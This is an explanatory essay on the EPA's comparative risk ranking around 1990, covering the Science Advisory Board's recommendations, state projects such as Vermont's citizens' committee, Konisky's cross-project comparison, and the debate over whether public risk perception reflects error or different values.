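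The health subcommittee's 1990 list had no low-risk group, and the subcommittee warned that more data might reveal further high risks, so the absence of waste sites from the list did not mean that the subcommittee had found them safe. People often read more into the list than it contained. Lash, for example, wrote in EPA Journal that both studies had found inactive hazardous waste sites far less significant than climate change or indoor air pollution. Reilly said in his speech that neither he nor the board was suggesting that the EPA abandon its work on hazardous waste.

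### Time, space and the insurance premium

The board thought that how long a harm lasts and how large an area it affects could guide a ranking even when other data were missing. Ecosystems usually recover from short-term damage, so the subcommittee rated oil spills a low risk, although the Exxon Valdez spill had happened only the year before. Draining a wetland or changing the climate can do permanent damage. The four high-risk ecological problems were all regional or global and would take a very long time to reverse. The subcommittee expected them to stay in the high group as the data improved.

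The EPA Science Advisory Board therefore argued that some risks are potentially so serious, and recovery from them so slow, that society should start reducing them before the science is complete, and treat the cost as "a kind of insurance premium". Suppose that spending $1 billion now would prevent $100 billion of irreversible damage that has a 5 percent chance of happening. The expected saving is $5 billion, so the spending is worthwhile even though it will probably turn out to have been unnecessary. Waiting for better data makes sense only if the damage can still be prevented later.

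The 1987 cancer group had done the opposite, ranking ozone depletion lower because the risk was uncertain. Soon after the 1990 review, there was evidence that the risk could be larger than estimated as well as smaller. Reilly reported in EPA Journal that, according to a NASA study of April 1991, the ozone layer over the United States had thinned by almost 5 percent since 1978, nearly twice the previous estimate. The EPA calculated that this could cause an additional 200,000 American deaths from skin cancer over 50 years, 21 times its earlier forecast.

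One upward revision does not show that uncertain risks are usually worse than expected. The argument also does not establish how large the premium should be. Anyone can describe a speculative disaster as vast and permanent, but if the probability in the example were 0.5 percent, the expected saving would be only $500 million, less than the cost. The board limited its claim to "some" problems with "somewhat" incomplete data but gave no threshold. It also did not apply the same reasoning to the health list, where weak data kept pesticide residues and consumer products out of the top four.

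Early action is easiest to justify when it brings other benefits. The board's example was energy conservation, which would slow the buildup of greenhouse gases and also improve air quality and reduce oil imports. Reilly relied on this easier case in his speech, defending the government's climate policy as a set of measures that "make sense in their own right". He noted that large cuts in carbon dioxide would be hard to get without new energy taxes or more nuclear power. The insurance argument is needed only for measures whose other benefits don't cover their cost, and Reilly did not propose any such measures for climate alone.

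### The ten recommendations

The board recommended that the EPA:

1. target its efforts at the greatest opportunities for reducing risk
2. attach as much importance to ecological risk as to human health risk
3. improve the data and methods for comparing risks
4. reflect risk-based priorities in its strategic planning
5. reflect them in its budget
6. use a wider range of tools, including market incentives and public information
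7. prefer preventing pollution to capturing it or cleaning it up
8. press for environmental concerns to count in energy, farm, tax and other federal policies
9. improve public understanding of risk and train more specialists
10. find better ways to value natural resources and long-term effects

The first recommendation is about opportunities to reduce risk, not simply the largest risks. Alm pointed out that a moderately high risk may be cheap to reduce while a higher one is expensive or impractical. His subcommittee therefore drew up 60 possible actions on 13 problems, with criteria for choosing among them, such as cost, speed and the likelihood of success. The board endorsed none of the 60, but it told the EPA to take the initiative on the most serious risks whether or not a law specifically required it to act. This was bold advice, because Congress set the agency's duties and deadlines.

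The board weighed ecological risk equally with health because damaged estuaries, soils and forests eventually harm people and their economies, and because ecosystems have a moral value of their own. Unlike the first reason, which rests partly on science, the second is a value judgment that most Americans did not seem to share. In an August 1990 survey that the Roper Organization described in EPA Journal, nearly three-quarters of respondents said the major reason to protect the environment was people's health, and about a fifth chose preserving natural places and things. Mark Sagoff, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, agreed with the board about ecosystems. But he argued that if the EPA may act on the belief that ecosystems are good in themselves, it may also act on the public's belief that certain kinds of pollution are wrong in themselves. The agency would then have a reason to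 act against some pollution that ranks low for risk.

The EPA Science Advisory Board's budget advice was more cautious than its talk of a new national policy. It asked for small, consistent shifts toward the problems with the greatest risks, using whatever discretion the law allowed. Spending did not have to be exactly proportional to risk, because some risks are cheap to reduce. The board suggested that the administrator tell program offices at the start of each budget cycle which high-risk problems seemed underfunded, and check again before the budget went to the White House's Office of Management and Budget. This would have required the EPA to compare its programs every year, which its usual budgeting did not do.

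Lawrie Mott, a scientist at the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, rejected the idea that the EPA had to choose among problems. She warned in EPA Journal that ranking would become "environmental triage", in which the top few problems saw progress and the rest were neglected, and said the country should find more money instead. John Graham, who directed Harvard's Center for Risk Analysis, replied in effect that the public was not offering unlimited money, since education, health care and other causes needed it too. Graham described Congress more accurately. But Mott's warning applies to any list that leaves problems out because of weak data, as the 1990 health list did.

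Graham also wrote that the board inevitably made sensitive value judgments when it advised the EPA on comparative risk, and that it should separate these from its science and say what they were. The board had acknowledged in general that it made such judgments, but had not identified which of its own placements depended on them. It did accept that experts should not settle questions of value alone. It noted that public views of risk often reflect concerns about justice and equity, and said that people who live with a risk should have a substantial voice in setting priorities. It therefore advised the EPA to include the public in future rankings and to give states money and technical help to do their own.

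## What did states and localities find when they ranked risks themselves?

The EPA was already helping states rank their own risks when the Science Advisory Board recommended it in 1990. In 1987, the agency's policy staff had begun a five-year plan to spread the method. They started with pilot projects in three of the agency's ten regional offices, which covered New England, the mid-Atlantic states and the Pacific Northwest. After seeing the results, the deputy administrator, Hank Habicht, asked the other seven regions to complete projects before the next annual planning meeting. Gutenson describes the regional projects as smaller versions of *Unfinished Business*. EPA staff did them, concentrated on problems the agency dealt with, and involved the public little, if at all.

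State projects began at about the same time. *A Focus on Risk* (Minard 1991) lists Colorado, Washington and Pennsylvania as the first states, followed by Vermont and Louisiana. Gutenson's list of the first state pilots has Vermont in place of Pennsylvania. By late 1991 about thirteen more states were due to receive EPA grants, and the agency wanted at least 25 states to have taken part by the end of 1992. In 1997 Gutenson counted 39 completed or current projects run by states, tribes and localities.

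In Minard's view, the EPA had two motives for having states rank their own risks. The largest risks in Vermont were not necessarily the largest in Louisiana or Colorado, so each state needed its own ranking. The agency also knew it could make big changes in federal priorities only if the public and Congress agreed, and state projects could reach more people than a staff study in Washington.

By 1997 the EPA required grant applicants to involve the main interested groups and the wider public, analyze risks to health, ecosystems and quality of life, rank the risks, and draw up strategies for reducing them. The participants made the decisions, including how to rank the risks.

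The Board had also advised the EPA to involve the public in future rankings. Some states were doing this before the Board reported. One was Vermont, where an official named Jonathan Lash, who co-chaired the committee that wrote *Reducing Risk*, started the project. *Comparative Risk Projects* (Konisky, 1999) explains that technical committees usually ranked the health risks, while citizens more often made the overall ranking that combined health, ecosystems and quality of life. The public took a more direct part in ranking health risks in Vermont and Minnesota.

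### Vermont's citizens' committee

Lash hired Richard Minard to direct the Vermont project in the fall of 1989. Most of what follows comes from Minard, who had reason to present the project favorably but was also open about its weaknesses.

Three technical work groups of state employees studied the same problems, one for risks to human health, one for risks to ecosystems and one for risks to quality of life. A 20-member Public Advisory Committee made the most important decisions. It chose and defined the problems, approved the methods and criteria, and ranked the problems at the end. A steering committee of department heads had formal authority over the project but never met.

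The citizens' committee began by asking Vermonters which environmental problems were most serious, and why. It held eleven public forums and received more than 400 survey responses, as Minard recounted in a magazine article, *Comparative Risk and the States* (1996). Many people objected to problems that threatened future generations, that others had unfairly imposed on them, or that hurt their ability to relate to their land as their families had for generations. The committee turned these answers into seven criteria for quality of life: fairness, peace of mind, aesthetics, sense of community, recreation, the economy, and the interests of future generations.

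Meanwhile the work groups had drawn up a list of problems with as little overlap as possible. The committee changed the list to reflect what it had heard from the public. This took several meetings and ballots, and the work groups appealed the result before everyone was satisfied enough to proceed.

The work groups then spent their limited research time on problems that needed Vermont data. For problems that affected most of the country in similar ways, such as ozone depletion, climate change and indoor air pollution, they relied heavily on data from other projects. They filled the gaps with professional judgment, as the EPA's staff had done in 1987.

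The quality-of-life group, which had the least conventional job, used evidence ranging from the number of days people had to boil their water to polls on how strongly Vermonters felt about the look of the landscape. The group concluded that landfills mattered more for their effects on aesthetics, fairness and peace of mind than for their effects on health or the environment. A project that counted only illness and ecological damage would have missed those larger effects.

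Estimating the harm in dollars worked less well. Vermont's economists estimated the costs of each problem, but in most cases they refused to add them up because so much was missing that the total would have misled people. Washington and Colorado threw out or played down most of the economic analyses they had commissioned. Officials did not trust the numbers and feared that dollar figures would dominate every later decision.

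The citizens' committee attended three training sessions with outside experts, spent a weekend being briefed by the work groups, and held another round of forums. It then ranked the problems four times: for health, for ecosystems, for quality of life, and for all three together. The EPA's staff had declined to make a combined ranking in 1987, and most EPA-sponsored projects also declined because nobody could find a scientific formula for it. Vermont's committee made its combined ranking by judgment. Minard argued that legislatures combine unlike priorities every time they pass a budget, and that a committee could do the same if it was open about its values and did not call the result scientific.

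The committee ranked indoor air pollution first among health risks. Toxic substances in the household and those in the workplace tied for second. Drinking water came fifth, and hazardous and radioactive waste came eighth, ahead of only solid waste and pests.

Survey respondents feared contaminated drinking water most, and indoor air pollution and radon least. After a year of study, the committee placed indoor air and radon among the state's highest risks and drinking water somewhere in the middle. Minard added that Vermont's budget priorities were much closer to the survey's ranking than to the committee's. The EPA's staff had reported the same pattern for the whole country.

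The Vermont survey and ranking came from different people, so comparing them cannot show how far the committee members' own views moved once they saw the evidence. Ken Jones ran the Green Mountain Institute for Environmental Democracy, a Vermont organization whose staff interviewed participants in many state projects. His *Can Comparative Risk Be Used to Develop Better Environmental Decisions?* (1997) cites Vermont as a well-documented change of opinion. But neither he nor Minard reports polling the 20 committee members before they started, and Minard described the survey as informal.

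The committee may also have agreed with the experts partly because its members learned about the risks from the technical groups, who themselves thought indoor air was probably a much greater threat to health than hazardous waste or polluted surface water. Jones's interviews suggested that people who took part in projects typically shifted their views in similar ways, but Jones did not expect people who saw only the published ranking to change their views much.

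### Different designs in other states

Washington State's project, Environment 2010, was larger. Christine Gregoire, the director of the state's Department of Ecology, started it in 1988, according to David Clarke's encyclopedia entry on comparative risk. Its technical committees drew on 19 state agencies. Its public advisory committee had 34 members, including prominent legislators and members of interest groups. The analysts' reports on 23 environmental threats fill 967 pages in the Washington State Department of Ecology's *Environment 2010* (1989). Most projects ranked risks from current pollution, but Washington also considered future risks.

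The participants sorted the 23 threats into five priority levels. Outdoor air pollution, direct discharges into water and polluted runoff ranked highest. Litter, storage tanks and non-ionizing radiation, the kind that power lines and radio transmitters give off, ranked lowest. The 1987 study had also ranked tanks low. Washington's top three were all outdoor problems, whereas Vermont's committee had ranked indoor air first for health. One likely reason is that Washington's list covered damage to ecosystems as well as to health, and indoor air pollution harms only people. The state drew on the ranking for an action plan and several laws, including a 1991 clean air act.

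Louisiana put more of its effort into public meetings. It held town meetings across the state to involve residents directly in the decisions, and a large "environmental summit" to build support for reducing the risks. Washington also held a summit. Vermont had given its citizens' committee unusual power over the ranking, but the state did much less public outreach afterward. A new governor took office in January 1991 and folded the second half of the project, which was supposed to produce strategies for reducing the risks, into an internal review of the state's environmental programs.

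States also differed in how they arrived at a ranking. Jones describes three of them:

- In Michigan, a consulting firm coordinated committees of scientists, citizens and officials. The scientists wrote their papers without many public meetings, and the ranking followed quickly.
- In Maine, representatives of industry, government, environmental groups and communities worked together for three years. A subcommittee spent six months designing the ranking procedure, and the participants overhauled it within three hours of starting.
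- In Ohio, the advisory committee published a draft ranking and asked for comments. It then reconsidered some of its criteria, which changed the final ranking.

Ohio shows how much a ranking can depend on values. The committee reordered the risks because public comments had changed its view of what to count.

Some participants in the California Comparative Risk Project doubted from the start that comparing risks was a good idea. The state's environmental protection agency sponsored the project, and nearly 300 volunteers from industry, agriculture, universities, government, community groups and environmental organizations worked on it for two and a half years. Its report, *Toward the 21st Century* (1994), explains that a growing debate about the limits of risk ranking led the project to look at other considerations as well. Besides the team that ranked risks, the organizers set up groups on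 economics, education and environmental justice, which concerns whether some communities bear more than their share of pollution.

California's technical teams carried out one of the most extensive analyses of any project. But Jones wrote in 1997 that the main citizens' committee had not been given the chance to review it fully, and that no risk ranking had followed. Konisky still includes a California health ranking in the national comparison. Probably the technical teams sorted the health risks into categories and the citizens' committee never made its own ranking.

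The citizens' committee advised the state to use risk rankings alongside other factors, such as cost, public opinion, opportunities to prevent pollution, and unequal effects on different groups. Vermont's committee had made fairness a ranking criterion, while California's treated it as something to weigh after the risks had been compared. States that cared equally about fairness could therefore publish different rankings.

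### Comparing 39 health rankings

Konisky, a researcher at Resources for the Future, tried to find out which health risks the completed projects most often ranked high. The comparison covered 39 rankings from 36 projects, because three projects had ranked cancer and other harm to health separately. Three of the rankings, which Konisky sets side by side, show why comparing them was difficult. EPA Region 10 is the agency's office for the Pacific Northwest.

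| Problem | EPA Region 10 | Vermont (1 is the highest risk) | Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air | Radon high; other indoor air high | 1 | Radon high; tobacco smoke high; asbestos low |
| Outdoor air | Toxic pollutants and small particles high; criteria pollutants medium | 4 | Fine particles high; hazardous pollutants medium; most others low |
| Drinking water | Medium to high | 5 | Medium |
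| Hazardous waste | Abandoned sites medium to low; active sites low | 8 | Abandoned sites low; active sites low |
| Storage tanks | Low | Not listed | Low |

To make the rankings comparable, Konisky first merged related problems into broad categories, such as indoor air pollution, and then converted every ranking to high, medium or low. For numbered lists, roughly the top third became high and the bottom third low, so Vermont's fourth place for outdoor air counted as medium. For lists that already used categories, only the top category became high and only the bottom one low. Louisiana had five categories, starting with "very high", so a problem it called "high" counted as medium.

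The third step was to choose a single value for each merged category. Konisky tried two rules and used Arizona's indoor air category to show the difference. Arizona's experts had ranked asbestos low and both tobacco smoke and radon high. With low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, the scores are 1, 3 and 3. The "highest" rule takes the largest score, 3, which makes indoor air a high risk. The "average" rule takes the mean, 2.33, which rounds to 2 and makes it a medium risk.

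Taking the highest score favors problems that a project has split into many parts, because each part is another chance to score high. Averaging the scores lets a minor part pull down a serious one. If Arizona had left asbestos off its list, indoor air would have averaged 3 and counted as high, even though the air itself would have been the same.

The three parts of outdoor air in Arizona scored 3, 2 and 1, so it should likewise rank high under the first rule and medium under the second. Konisky lists it as medium under both, apparently by mistake. If the mistake carried over into the national count, it would change the total for outdoor air by only one.

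The next table gives some of the results under the highest rule.

| Problem | Rankings that included it | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air pollution | 36 | 29 | 7 | 0 |
| Outdoor air pollution | 37 | 20 | 17 | 0 |
| Lead | 17 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Pesticides | 23 | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| Ozone depletion | 18 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Drinking water pollution | 30 | 6 | 21 | 3 |
| Hazardous waste | 32 | 3 | 24 | 5 |
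| Storage tanks | 27 | 0 | 14 | 13 |

Indoor air comes first whichever rule is used, though the average rule lowers its number of high rankings from 29 to 27. Outdoor air falls from 20 to 13 because projects split it into parts more often than any other problem and usually ranked some parts much lower than others. Hazardous waste stays at 3.

Participants rated hazardous waste high in three of the 32 rankings, low in five, and medium in 24. Medium could include anything from the second-highest group to the second-lowest. The results suggest that participants thought hazardous waste was a smaller threat to health than indoor air, but they don't show that participants thought it was trivial.

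Counting high rankings also favors problems that nearly every project listed. Lead was high in only nine rankings, but only 17 included it as a separate problem, so its rate was 53 percent, almost the same as the 54 percent for outdoor air. A problem's absence from a list is weak evidence that its risk is low. Konisky (2001) warned in *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis*, a later version of the analysis, that a project might leave out a problem because it was another agency's responsibility, or include one because it was in the news.

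Konisky also tested the cut-offs for numbered lists by counting only the top quarter as high and the bottom quarter as low. The final order did not change, mainly because only six of the 39 rankings relied on numbers alone.

Jones had earlier looked at rankings from different projects, seen no dramatic trends, and thought it was probably inappropriate to draw conclusions from them as a group. But Jones gave no tally, and Konisky's count shows a clear pattern at the top of the health list. Jones's caution is more justified for the middle of the list, where grouping the problems differently could easily change the order.

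### How much the agreement proves

The projects' agreement about the health risks of indoor air is weaker evidence than it would be if 29 teams had each measured those risks for themselves, because the projects were far from independent. Minard wrote in 1996 that the state projects had a "common root" in the EPA's 1987 study. Most used problem lists that resembled the EPA's, although no two lists were identical, and nearly all ranked residual risk, as the EPA had. Many later projects started from a guidebook that the EPA published in 1993. The agency also produced 12 of the 39 rankings itself: two in the 1987 study and one in each of its ten regions.

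The pattern holds without the EPA's own 12 rankings. Even if all 12 placed indoor air high, at least 17 of the other 27 did too. Shared data are a more serious problem. Vermont borrowed most of its data on indoor air, the problem on which the rankings agree most, from other projects. If other states did the same, their rankings would repeat any large error in the EPA's estimate for radon. The best evidence that radon is a serious risk is still the human data behind that estimate, and another state ranking based on the same data adds little.

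The projects departed from the EPA's list when local conditions warranted it. Arizona's experts added allergens and valley fever, a lung infection caused by a fungus in desert soil, and ranked them high. Minnesota added feedlots. Vermont's participants reviewed the available data on the state's own hazardous waste sites before concluding that indoor air was the greater threat. State findings on waste may be more independent than those on indoor air, because the danger from a waste site depends heavily on local facts, such as who drinks the groundwater nearby.

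Vermont's committee also included people with no stake in confirming the EPA's conclusions, such as elected officials and representatives of business and environmental groups. The committee had a year to question the evidence and still ranked indoor air first. This suggests the EPA's conclusion could persuade a mixed group of citizens, which matters to an agency that needs public support. It is much weaker evidence that the EPA's estimates were correct, because the committee had no separate measurements to check them.

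## Was the public mistaken about the risks, or weighing something else?

The EPA's staff and most of the state projects judged indoor air pollution a greater threat to health than hazardous waste. Opinion polls suggested that most Americans believed the opposite. If people had the facts wrong, the EPA could try to inform them and, where that failed, follow its experts, but if they cared about something the experts had left out, the agency had a reason to consider the polls when setting priorities.

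### What the pollsters asked

The 1987 task force relied on polls that the Roper Organization had taken between 1984 and 1986. Frederick Allen's article in EPA Journal gives the order of concern, from highest to lowest:

- High: chemical waste disposal, water pollution, accidents at chemical plants, outdoor air pollution
- Medium: oil tanker spills, pollutants on the job, pesticides on food, other pesticide risks, contaminated drinking water
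- Low: indoor air pollution, chemicals in consumer products, genetic engineering, strip-mining waste, non-nuclear radiation, global warming

These entries only loosely matched the EPA's 31 problem areas. Water pollution came second and contaminated drinking water ninth, although drinking is one of the main ways polluted water can make people ill. Respondents may have been thinking of dirty rivers when they ranked water pollution. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, summarizing the same polls, lists air pollution from chemical plants where Allen lists the much broader problem of outdoor air pollution.

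Roper then worked with the EPA on a list of 29 problems designed for comparison with the experts' rankings. Interviewers asked national samples of adults about the list, in their homes, in early 1988 and again in early 1990. Thomas Miller and Edward Keller of Roper reported the results in EPA Journal in 1991. Hazardous waste sites, active and abandoned, topped the list, and 67 percent of respondents in 1990 called the active sites "very serious". Indoor air pollution, X-rays and microwave ovens, which only 13 percent called very serious, were near the bottom. Few people worried about radon, and their number was falling.

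Opinion on some other problems changed quickly, as this table shows. The last column gives the 1990 assessment by the Science Advisory Board's ecology and welfare subcommittee.

| Problem | "Very serious", 1988 | "Very serious", 1990 | Subcommittee's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | 47% | 60% | High |
| Greenhouse effect | 33% | 48% | High |
| Accidental oil spills | 38% | 60% | Low |

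The public had moved toward the experts on the first two problems and away from them on the third. According to a photo caption elsewhere in the same issue of EPA Journal, the public ranked ozone depletion and global warming medium to low in polls. The ranking for ozone depletion was already out of date, because Miller and Keller place it among the public's leading worries.

### Does concern measure a belief about risk?

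Someone who calls a waste site "very serious" could mean that the site is dangerous, that its owner behaved badly, or that the government is doing too little. Roper's question did not separate these meanings, and none of them is an estimate of how many people the site will harm. Respondents also didn't have to choose among the problems. Majorities called 28 of the 29 at least somewhat serious, which gives an agency with a fixed budget little help in setting priorities.

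The wording of poll questions made a large difference. In 1990, 51 percent of one national Roper sample called "solid waste created by people's litter and trash" very serious, but only 31 percent of another sample said the same of "non-hazardous waste sites such as trash from households and industry". That 20-point gap is larger than the two-year rise in concern about ozone or the greenhouse effect. Miller and Keller thought the word "non-hazardous" had reassured people, though they also suggested that household trash was familiar and close to home.

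The top two problems on Roper's list both had "hazardous" in their names, which may have raised their ranking. The label can't be the whole explanation, because waste also came first in the earlier polls, under the plainer name of chemical waste disposal.

Answers also depend on whether the interviewer raises the subject. According to Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern*, few Americans in 1977 named the environment when asked for their biggest problem, and most mentioned prices or unemployment. Many more expressed concern when asked about it directly. In Harris polls, the share calling air pollution very serious was 34 percent in 1973 and had almost doubled by the fall of 1976, even though nearly six in ten people thought the country was making progress against pollution.

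Some respondents may have answered according to who they thought was responsible for a problem. In *What Risks Are People Concerned About*, Fischer, Morgan and colleagues (1991) asked people to list, in their own words, every risk that concerned them, and then to answer questions about the five that concerned them most. Respondents generally held themselves responsible for threats to their own health and assigned government more of the responsibility for environmental risks, especially pollutants. The sample was varied but not random, so the result may not hold for the whole country. If it does, a homeowner could regard radon as a real danger, like a poor diet, without considering it an environmental problem for the government.

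Concern about oil spills rose after the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Miller and Keller attributed the increase to news coverage, but the accident also showed people how large an American spill could be. The public may have learned something true about the worst case and still had a poor idea of how spills compare with other problems over many years.

### How people rate hazards

Psychologists had been studying what people mean by "risky" since the 1970s. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein had people rate long lists of hazards and looked for patterns in the ratings. This work became known as psychometric research on risk.

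Flynn's *Public Perception of Risk* describes a comparison in which 40 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, and 15 professional risk assessors judged the risks of 30 activities and technologies. The League members ranked nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd, while the assessors ranked them 20th and seventh.

The Oregon researchers also asked lay people how many Americans each hazard killed in an average year. The experts' ratings of risk closely followed the death statistics, but the League members' ratings only loosely followed even their own estimates of deaths. The League members thought nuclear power killed fewer people in a typical year than anything else on the list but still rated it the riskiest, so they were evidently not using "risk" to mean average deaths.

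Many lay people also expected that a disastrous year for nuclear power could kill tens of thousands. They therefore disagreed with the experts partly about values and partly about how large a reactor accident was likely to be. A question about average deaths does not measure the second disagreement.

To find out what else mattered, the researchers had people score each hazard on qualities such as whether exposure was voluntary and whether scientists understood the danger. Many of these scores rose and fell together. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions behind many related scores, and found two main ones:

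- **Dread risk** is high when people feel they cannot control a hazard, when it could kill many at once, when its effects are fatal, and when the people who bear the risk are not the ones who benefit.
- **Unknown risk** is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, poorly understood, or slow to show its effects.

Nuclear power scored high on both. Dread was the better predictor of lay opinion. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people thought it was and the more they wanted the government to regulate it.

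The early studies used small groups, and League members in one Oregon city were not typical Americans. The factor analysis also used average scores for each hazard, which hide disagreement among individuals. *Things Aren't Always What They Seem*, a Project Learning Tree teaching guide, reports later doctoral research by Slimak, from 2003, that compared a random national sample of adults with EPA professionals on 24 risks. The public was more concerned about unlikely events with severe consequences.

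Lay people can still be wrong about how many deaths a risk causes. The Oregon group found that people could usually tell common causes of death from rare ones, but overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and underestimated deaths from less dramatic ones such as strokes. Allen used this finding to help explain the public's disagreement with the EPA's task force. The finding is a reason to suspect that the public was mistaken, but it doesn't show that the public was wrong about any particular problem.

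### Radon and hazardous waste

One way to tell an error from a difference in values is to ask whether both sides would still disagree if they accepted the same estimate of harm. The answer is different for radon than for hazardous waste.

In the Roper figures in Allen's article, 76 percent of respondents called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" problem. Only 36 percent knew of a toxic waste problem in their own community, and 16 percent thought toxic waste was close enough to their homes to threaten their health. Most of the people who called waste a most serious problem therefore didn't think it endangered them. This fits poorly with Allen's suggestion that experts look at risk to society as a whole while the public takes a more personal view.

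The public seems to have understood the experts' point that the danger is concentrated in certain places. Allen offered other reasons for the public's concern. Waste sites intrude on people who never agreed to them, there is usually a company to blame, and neighbors see little benefit. Polluted groundwater can also stay polluted for a very long time. A person could accept the EPA's estimate of deaths and still be concerned for these reasons.

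The public was probably also wrong about some of the facts. Sixteen percent of American adults in the mid-1980s was nearly 30 million people, and the task force believed that relatively few people lived near enough to a site to be directly affected. But the task force had extrapolated its own estimate of cancers caused by abandoned sites from data on 35 sites, so it could not say precisely how wrong the public was.

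The public's low concern about radon is harder to explain by values. Radon is natural, so nobody is to blame for it, and people can test for it and ventilate their homes. That could explain why they are not angry about radon or do not expect the EPA to deal with it, but not why people who care about their families' health would ignore a leading cause of lung cancer in their own homes.

Many people apparently did not know what radon does. Miller and Keller found respondents as concerned about its effects on nature and wildlife as on human health. Radon is dangerous because it collects inside buildings, and the EPA's experts considered it trivial for ecosystems. Low concern about it therefore looks more like a gap in knowledge than a sign that people were weighing something else. Vermont's results are consistent with this, since citizens who studied the evidence for a year ranked indoor air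 far higher than respondents to the state's informal survey did.

Allen similarly thought global warming ranked last because it was unfamiliar, far off and had no single culprit, and he expected concern to rise as people learned about it. Concern did rise between 1988 and 1990, but concern about oil spills rose more, so an increase alone cannot show that people were learning how risks compare.

Wilson Quarterly's *Muddling Through* claims that EPA surveys regularly show that Americans "misjudge these risks", and quotes the Science Advisory Board in support. But in the quoted passage, the Board said only that the public and the professionals considered different risks most serious. In another passage, which the 1991 EPA Journal reprinted, the Board wrote that the public might lack information or might be "reacting rationally" to some quality of a risk that the experts had failed to consider.

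Experts' statements of fact can depend on their own value judgments. Hammitt, in *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, gives the example of a chemical that regulators will call a carcinogen only if its chance of causing cancer exceeds one in a million. No practical experiment can detect so small a risk. Scientists who presume the chemical safe until they have evidence of harm will therefore find it safe, while those who presume it hazardous until they have evidence of safety will find it hazardous from the same data. Which presumption they start with depends on which mistake seems worse to them.

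Michael Gruber, an EPA staff member, wrote in EPA Journal's *Our Environmental Priorities* (1988) that the public had difficulty telling such choices from scientific findings. Judging from countless public meetings, he also thought Americans would tolerate virtually no risk from toxic contamination, although they wanted the cheap energy, food and consumer goods that produce it. A preference for no risk is difficult to defend as a considered judgment if the people who hold it also reject the sacrifices it would require.

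### Hornstein's critique and its critics

Donald Hornstein, a law professor, made a broader case against comparative risk analysis in a 1992 *Columbia Law Review* article and a 1994 book chapter. Esty's *What's the Risk in Risk?* sets out the main points of that case to answer them. Esty taught at Yale and had been a senior official in the EPA's policy office, so he was defending an approach he had helped to run.

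Hornstein distinguished a "hard" version of the method from a "soft" one. In the hard version, analysts put a money value on every cost and benefit and choose the policy with the largest net gain. In the soft version, the comparison is one guide among several, because some values are difficult to quantify. *Unfinished Business* and *Reducing Risk* fit the soft version, since neither turned its ranking directly into a budget.

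Hornstein's first objection was that the method can neglect how harm is distributed. A ranking by total deaths can put a small group at high individual risk, such as the neighbors of a smelter, below a large population at low risk, even if those neighbors are poor and had no say in where the smelter was built.

Hornstein's second objection was that a technical process favors groups that can regularly pay for scientists, economists, lawyers and public relations firms. He argued that ordinary citizens have more influence in "republican moments", when outrage at a disaster pushes Congress to disregard the usual lobbies and pass the stronger laws the public wants. If so, an agency that discounts outrage as ignorance weakens one of the few sources of influence that people without money have.

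Esty accepted that lobbies manipulate regulation but thought Hornstein had misidentified the cause. In his view, an open analysis with clear rules is easier to check than a decision made without analysis. He also pointed out that outrage can produce bad laws. Public alarm over Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump, led to Superfund, which Esty called one of the most poorly designed and wasteful environmental programs.

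Political pressure can be unfair too. In an example Esty took from *Risk vs. Risk*, a 1995 book edited by John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, a well-organized community that fights off an incinerator may push it into a community with less influence. An analysis that counted the risk to both places would at least show that the risk had been moved.

Esty's point about openness is persuasive only if outsiders can follow and challenge the analysis. He also favored Judge Stephen Breyer's proposal for a small group of expert risk managers inside the government, partly insulated from politics, which would do little to address Hornstein's concern about voice. On distribution, Esty replied that fairness depended on how analysts assess risk and how officials use the results, and was no reason to give up comparing risks. This fairly answers the charge that the method must ignore distribution, but the 1987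 cancer group had ranked mainly by total cases, as one would expect from Hornstein's objection.

### The argument in EPA Journal

Contributors to the 1991 forum in EPA Journal had debated the same issue. Steve Symms, a Republican senator from Idaho, thought it obvious that the EPA should tackle the highest risks first, and that doing otherwise would "throw away human lives needlessly".

The philosopher Mark Sagoff disagreed that safety was the only goal. He wrote that, according to FBI figures, terrorist attacks killed or injured nobody in the United States from 1987 to 1989, while lightning killed more than 200 Americans. People still worry more about terrorism, because it is an attack on the principles of civil life as well as on its victims. Sagoff thought people were right to resent careless handling of hazardous waste more than radon, for much the same reason. He saw environmental law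 as an extension of criminal law and the law of negligence, which also enforce rules about how people should treat one another.

The comparison with lightning is weaker than it looks, because three years is too short a period to measure the risk of a rare event that could kill thousands. The count might also have been higher without the money already spent on preventing attacks. Worry about terrorism could therefore rest partly on an ordinary estimate of risk. But Sagoff's main point doesn't depend on the numbers. Most people think a death caused by someone's negligence is worse, in one respect, than a death from natural causes.

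Sagoff didn't settle how much that difference should count. If money spent on a waste site would have prevented more deaths if spent on reducing radon, those who prefer the waste site have to decide how many extra deaths the principle is worth. J. Roy Rowland, a Democratic congressman from Georgia, gave a moderate version of this reply in the forum, arguing that risk analysis cannot replace moral values but can inform people who are trying to act on them.

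Others pointed to choices that could not be made by calculation. Frank Mirer, a toxicologist with the United Auto Workers, asked how scientists should decide between a high risk to a small group, such as workers who apply pesticides, and a small risk to everyone who eats the treated food. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan supported ranking but noted that the costs of protection also fall unequally. Appalachian coal miners, for example, would pay far more than the average citizen for reducing acid rain.

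Public feeling could also change a company's behavior without any finding of high risk. Nicholas Reding, an executive at the chemical company Monsanto, wrote that the company had promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 percent by the end of 1992, although its own data indicated no health risk to workers or neighbors. Symms would presumably call this a waste of money, while Sagoff might see it as a company accepting a duty to its neighbors. Monsanto had an interest in saying that its emissions were harmless, so the example does not prove that the neighbors were wrong to worry.

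Miller and Keller, the pollsters, advised against trying to bring public opinion precisely into line with the experts' view, because that would take too much time and teaching. They thought officials should instead win enough trust that the public would leave specific risk assessments to experts. Leaving it to experts would be reasonable for estimating how many cancers radon causes, but much less so for deciding whether an imposed risk is worse than a natural one, because toxicologists have no special knowledge of that.

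### Ranking with the facts in hand

Hammitt concluded from this that if the aim is to get the most risk reduction for a given budget, experts can do most of the ranking, using existing research on what people value. If the aim is a political agreement, elected officials, interest groups and ordinary citizens have to take part. Even then, as the economist Kenneth Arrow proved, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can always satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions.

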